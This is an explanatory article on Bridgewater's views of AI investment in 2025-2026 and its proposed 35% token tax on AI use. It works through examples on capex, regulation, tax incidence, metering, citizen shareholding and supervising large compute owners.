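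In a December 2025 Bridgewater letter, Jensen wrote that valuations assumed significant growth, "albeit not exponential". In a July 2026 letter, the firm's three co-CIOs wrote that over the previous quarter markets had come to price in exponential growth in capex, "raising the hurdle for outperformance". An investor who agreed with Bridgewater's forecast in January could profit from it because others did not yet believe it. By the summer the forecast was worth much less to investors, even though it was turning out to be correct.

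Higher capex means more sales for Nvidia but less cash for shareholders of hyperscalers such as Meta and Alphabet, so news of higher spending can raise Nvidia's share price and lower the hyperscalers'.

Bridgewater's regulatory filing for the end of June shows that it had sold some of its AI shares but was still invested in AI. It held about $24.4 billion of US-listed stocks and funds. Apart from three funds that track the S&P 500, its ten largest holdings were all related to AI, and it reduced every one of them during the quarter, 金融界 reports. It cut its stake in Nvidia by 18% and more than doubled its stake in the power producer Vistra, according to Insider Monkey's *Bridgewater Cut Nvidia 18% and More Than Doubled Vistra*. The co-CIOs had expected electricity to be one of the inputs that would run short.

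Dalio had left the firm the year before these sales, though some commentators link them with his warnings. Selling also doesn't mean that Jensen considers the shares a bubble, since a fairly priced share offers little chance of an unusual profit either. Filings of this kind leave out short positions (bets that a price will fall) and most derivatives, so a fund can list Nvidia among its largest holdings while having very little overall exposure to its share price.

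The October falls made the small position look well timed, though one month is weak evidence. The falls had no visible effect on construction. Similarly, British railway shares peaked in 1845, but spending on new lines kept rising until 1847. The companies already had permission to build, and their shareholders were legally bound to keep paying in the money they had promised.

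## Political backlash and Bridgewater's proposals

Governments can block construction, tax profits or take companies over, so the return on AI investment also depends on politics. In Bridgewater's January letter, the three co-CIOs wrote that it was "easy to imagine" objections to how the gains from AI were shared leading to "taxation/nationalization". They listed a political backlash that hurts investors among the possibilities for 2026. In August, Jensen and Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, called for government action, including a tax on AI use.

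### What the backlash changed

Local opposition to data centers was already strong before 2026. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. But a company that loses one site can look for another. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would keep looking in the same part of the state. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centers, but the governor vetoed it. The ban would hardly have affected the hyperscalers anyway, because Maine has few large data centers.

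Rising power bills have influenced voters. In November 2025, Georgians replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after a campaign largely about those bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that cover the cost of powering its data centers, and in March the largest AI companies signed a similar pledge at the White House. The companies can easily afford this, since the $6.5 billion that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction is less than 1% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

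These disputes had more effect on where and when companies built than on how much they spent. Permit problems are delaying the Nebius site in New Jersey, for example, but the four companies raised their combined spending plans during the year.

AI was also an issue in the November elections. MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), published in late August, called it a growing issue, especially over data centers, and predicted that it would be a top issue in the 2028 presidential election. Jensen had made a similar guess in December 2025. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Voters were also concerned about a war and high energy prices, so the result alone is weak evidence of their views on AI.

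Federal oversight of new models has so far been mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for cooperation between the government and the developers of advanced models, according to Eastmoney's *桥水联席CIO警告：政府干预或会增加AI投资不确定性* (2026). The order also included plans for a group to share information about security flaws that AI systems discover. These measures do not limit what a company may build and had no visible effect on investment.

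Stricter rules are now under discussion. Parekh describes a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Such a limit could reduce the compute laboratories need for training, but it would not affect their customers' demand for inference.

### How regulation could interrupt the spending

In their letter of July 27, 2026, the three co-CIOs shared Jensen's earlier view that higher interest rates or a moderate fall in share prices were unlikely to stop the spending, but thought that government regulation might. In the condensed version of the letter, Bridgewater gives regulation "an important role" in making harmful outcomes less likely, and adds that such outcomes would themselves slow adoption and progress. But regulation could also destabilize the AI capex cycle by lowering the return on capital, or just by making investors less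 certain about the long term.

Uncertainty can stop a project even when it is profitable on average. Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million. It will be worth $120 million if Congress leaves the industry alone and $90 million if Congress passes strict rules, and the two are equally likely. Building now brings an expected gain of $5 million. If the company waits a year to see what Congress does, it can build only in the good case, gaining $20 million half the time. That is an expected gain of $10 million, worth about $9 million today at a discount rate of 10%, so the company does better by waiting.

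Building now is the better choice if waiting would cost the company more than about $4 million in lost business. A hyperscaler worried about losing business to rivals will probably build anyway. A pension fund deciding whether to lend to a developer for 20 years has no such reason to hurry, so uncertainty about regulation is more likely to reduce spending by limiting outside funding than by deterring hyperscalers.

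Regulation can also raise the return. Suppose the same data center will be worth $120 million, or $40 million if a serious accident turns the public against AI. If the chance of an accident is 20%, the data center's expected value is $104 million. Rules that cost the owner $5 million but cut that chance to 5% raise the expected value to $111 million, net of the cost. The co-CIOs don't estimate either effect, so their argument doesn't show whether a given rule would help or hurt investors.

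Jensen thinks the danger of an accident is high. On a podcast on September 11, he compared the present to February 2020, just before the pandemic, and said that, judging by history, nobody would act until AI started killing people, according to Eastmoney's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026). If he is right, investors have more to fear from rules a government would rush out after an accident than from rules it writes now.

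### The August policy paper

Jensen, Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario published the paper *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime* on August 4. According to the summary in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights*, they argue that governments must act immediately to reduce the risks of widespread social disruption and catastrophic accidents so that AI's full potential can be realized.

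A New York Post report on October 5 brought the proposals to a wider public, and Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* summarized it the next day. Bridgewater wants a 35% "token tax" on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. The government would spend the revenue on shares in leading AI companies and give the shares to citizens. The revenue could also fund lower taxes on workers and help for people whose jobs AI replaces, though this would leave less money for buying shares.

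Bridgewater also wants closer supervision of the companies with the most compute, and regular government interviews with employees of AI labs about the risks of new models. The firm has discussed its ideas informally with policymakers from both parties. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) describes this as a move from publishing research to lobbying.

### How much AI use the tax assumes

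Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. At a rate of 35%, that requires taxable spending of

600 / 0.35 = $1,714 billion

"By 2030" could mean revenue in 2030 alone or the total up to then. If it means 2030 alone, Americans would spend $1.7 trillion on AI that year, or more than 4% of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of at least $50 billion in spring 2026, from customers worldwide. Sales would have to grow about 34-fold from that level, or 2.4-fold every year for four years.

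If $600 billion is the total for 2027 to 2030, much slower growth would be enough. Taxable spending that doubled every year would need to start at $114 billion in 2027 and reach $914 billion in 2030. That forecast is still very optimistic, but the laboratories' growth in early 2026 makes it much more believable than the other one.

Both calculations count spending after people have reacted to the tax. If sellers add the whole tax to their prices, revenue is

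R = τ × S × (1 + τ)^(−ε)

S is what customers would have spent without the tax, τ is the tax rate, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers react to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in price reduces use by about 1%.

| Elasticity of demand | Fall in AI use | Untaxed spending needed to raise $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $2.0 trillion |
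| 1 | 26% | $2.3 trillion |
| 2 | 45% | $3.1 trillion |

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI. Cheaper tokens have so far attracted many more users, which suggests that customers do respond to price.

### Who would pay

When compute is scarce, sellers would probably pay much of the tax at first. They can't quickly change how many data centers they have, and they would rather accept less for each token than leave chips idle. If customers will pay only $1.35 for a batch of tokens, the seller keeps $1 after a 35% tax. Companies that are turning customers away at current prices could pass on more of the tax. Over several years, companies can build less, so capacity grows more slowly and customers pay more.

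Either way, the tax would reduce the spending that the co-CIOs forecast. If servers last six years, the hyperscalers need about $232 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on their 2026 spending. If the tax covered all of that revenue and the companies bore all of it, they would keep $172 billion. After $93 billion of running costs, they would have $79 billion left, less than their $92 billion of depreciation. Customers would have to pay $313 billion to restore the companies' 10% return. The true effect would be much smaller because a lot of the companies' revenue doesn't come from AI, but a 35% rate is high enough to make some profitable investments unprofitable.

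Bridgewater's main justification for the tax is that AI-generated work should not have a tax advantage over human labor. The 35% rate is reasonable by that standard. The tax is added to the price, so it makes up 26% of the total the customer pays, while income and payroll taxes take about 30% of the cost of employing an average single worker in the United States, according to the OECD.

But the tax does little to protect workers. It changes an employer's decision only where AI costs between 74% and 100% as much as a person. If a company can replace $100,000 of work with $5,000 of AI, the tax adds $1,750 and the company replaces the worker anyway. The tax also falls on uses of AI that replace nobody, such as a laboratory's search for new drugs.

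An essay in Fortune (2026) opposes any special tax on AI. It argues that good tax policy has simple rules, low rates and broad bases, and does not penalize investment. It also argues that fears about the labor market are still "pure speculation". Bridgewater's own June analysis found little sign that AI was replacing workers, so the firm is proposing to act before most of the evidence is available. Jensen and Bar Dea reply that waiting until businesses depend on AI would make its disruptive effects much harder to deal with. The long fall in labor's share of income gives their case only limited support.

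### Measuring AI use

Critics also doubt that a government can meter AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a way to do it in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. The developer would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens, and the cloud company running the model would check the developer's figures. If the cloud company couldn't verify the token count from outside, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. If that failed too, auditors would inspect the system itself.

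Tokens are an inconsistent unit to tax, because models divide text into them differently and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids this problem, but many products don't have a separate bill for tokens. Microsoft sells AI as part of its office software, and Meta offers it free and earns money from advertising. Tax officials would need to decide how much of the price or advertising revenue to count as AI use.

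The audit also works best when the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google is both a cloud company and a developer, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that fills both roles, but that company would then be checking itself.

A token tax is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a company that runs one on its own servers buys no tokens. If a company pays $1 million a year for tokens and could run an open-weight model for $1.2 million, it has no reason to switch today. With the tax, its tokens would cost $1.35 million, and it would save money by switching. Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem that researchers still have to solve. A tax on computation would cover these companies too, but they think it would do more harm to innovation.

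They would also tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. That is standard advice for a consumption tax, but it conflicts with Bridgewater's aim. Employers choose between people and AI, so a tax that exempts their purchases can't remove AI's advantage over human labor. It would also raise far less money.

Moving servers abroad would not avoid the tax, since Irwin and colleagues propose collecting it where people use the model. A company could still avoid it by moving the work. For example, an American bank that has its software written in India could buy the tokens there too. The United States or China might also use its power to block such taxes in countries without large AI companies.

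### Shares for citizens

If $600 billion of shares were split equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get about $1,760 worth. Jensen prefers shares to a basic income because shares give people a stake in the economy and leave politicians less control over when and how people receive the benefits.

Critics cited by HedgeCo.Net ask whether the government's share purchases would amount to public support for the industry. The purchases would raise demand for AI shares, which would benefit existing shareholders. If the government bought newly issued shares, some of the money from the tax on the industry's sales would return to the companies as capital, which they could spend on more data centers. This would help laboratories that, in Jensen's view, face a funding crunch.

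Citizens might also sell their shares. When Russia gave its people vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent this, but then somebody would have to vote the shares on the owners' behalf.

Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose avoiding the purchases by having the most important AI companies pay the tax in stock, according to TaxProf Blog's *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company with 100 million shares could give the public a 4.8% stake by issuing it 5 million more, without spending any cash. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and the government would not have to measure AI use.

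Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public stake. Under his bill, a fund would take half the equity of AI companies and pay Americans 5% a year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The president would nominate the seven commissioners who run the fund. The bill covers AI models, data centers and advanced robotics, and would require companies to separate their AI business from the rest, which would be very hard at a company like Google. OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Trump expressed sympathy for public ownership but then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary version, according to the LPE Project, a publisher of left-leaning legal scholarship.

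A government that owns AI shares has a conflict of interest, since strict safety rules could reduce the value of its holdings. Jensen's plan reduces this conflict by giving the shares directly to citizens, but millions of voters would then have a reason to oppose any rule that lowered the share price.

Other politicians would rather spend the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the revenue from a token tax on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In November, campaigners called for a tax on the fortunes that AI companies' stock market listings would create (Common Dreams, *Public Warning*, 2026). Congress had passed none of these taxes by early December.

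### Supervising the largest owners of compute

Jensen suggested extra scrutiny for companies that control more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity. He compared them to systemically important banks, which are so large that their failure could bring down others. Regulators test whether such banks could survive a crisis and require them to hold more capital and plan for an orderly failure.

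All four hyperscalers would probably be above 5%. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic would be depends on what "control" means, because they rent most of their compute. A rule based on ownership would cover Amazon's data centers but could miss the lab that uses them.

The threshold fits Jensen's worry about concentrated economic power better than his worry about accidents. A developer with 2% of the world's compute could still release a dangerous model. And since total compute is growing fast, a company's share could fall below 5% while its models became more capable every year.

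The interviews address accidents more directly and would apply to laboratories of any size. Employees often know about a problem before it appears in an official filing. But many own shares in their employer, and they may say little unless the law protects them.

### Taxation as a risk and as a remedy

In January Bridgewater presented taxation as something that might happen to investors, but in August it recommended a tax. The two positions are compatible if a moderate tax now makes a much harsher policy less likely. In July its co-CIOs warned that an uneven economy makes "radical policies that cause market disruption" more likely.

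If investors face a one-in-four chance that a hostile government will take half the value of their AI holdings, their expected loss is 12.5%. A tax that costs them 8% and removes that risk would leave them better off. If the tax only halves the risk, their total expected loss is almost 14%, and they would be better off without it. Such a deal is also hard to enforce, because no Congress can stop a later one from raising the rate. Once the government has a system for measuring AI use, a higher tax becomes easier to collect.

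Bridgewater stands to both gain and lose from its proposals. It acknowledged that it would be subject to the taxes and rules it recommends, and it uses a great deal of AI. Observers quoted by the New York Post noted that smoother adoption of AI could benefit its investments. Jas Sekhon, who wrote the Gemini 3 paper with Jensen, is now chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind and sits on Bridgewater's board. Google would almost certainly come under the 5% rule, so that connection gives Bridgewater a reason not to propose it. Because the firm's position in AI infrastructure is now small, a tax would cost its clients less than it would have two years earlier.
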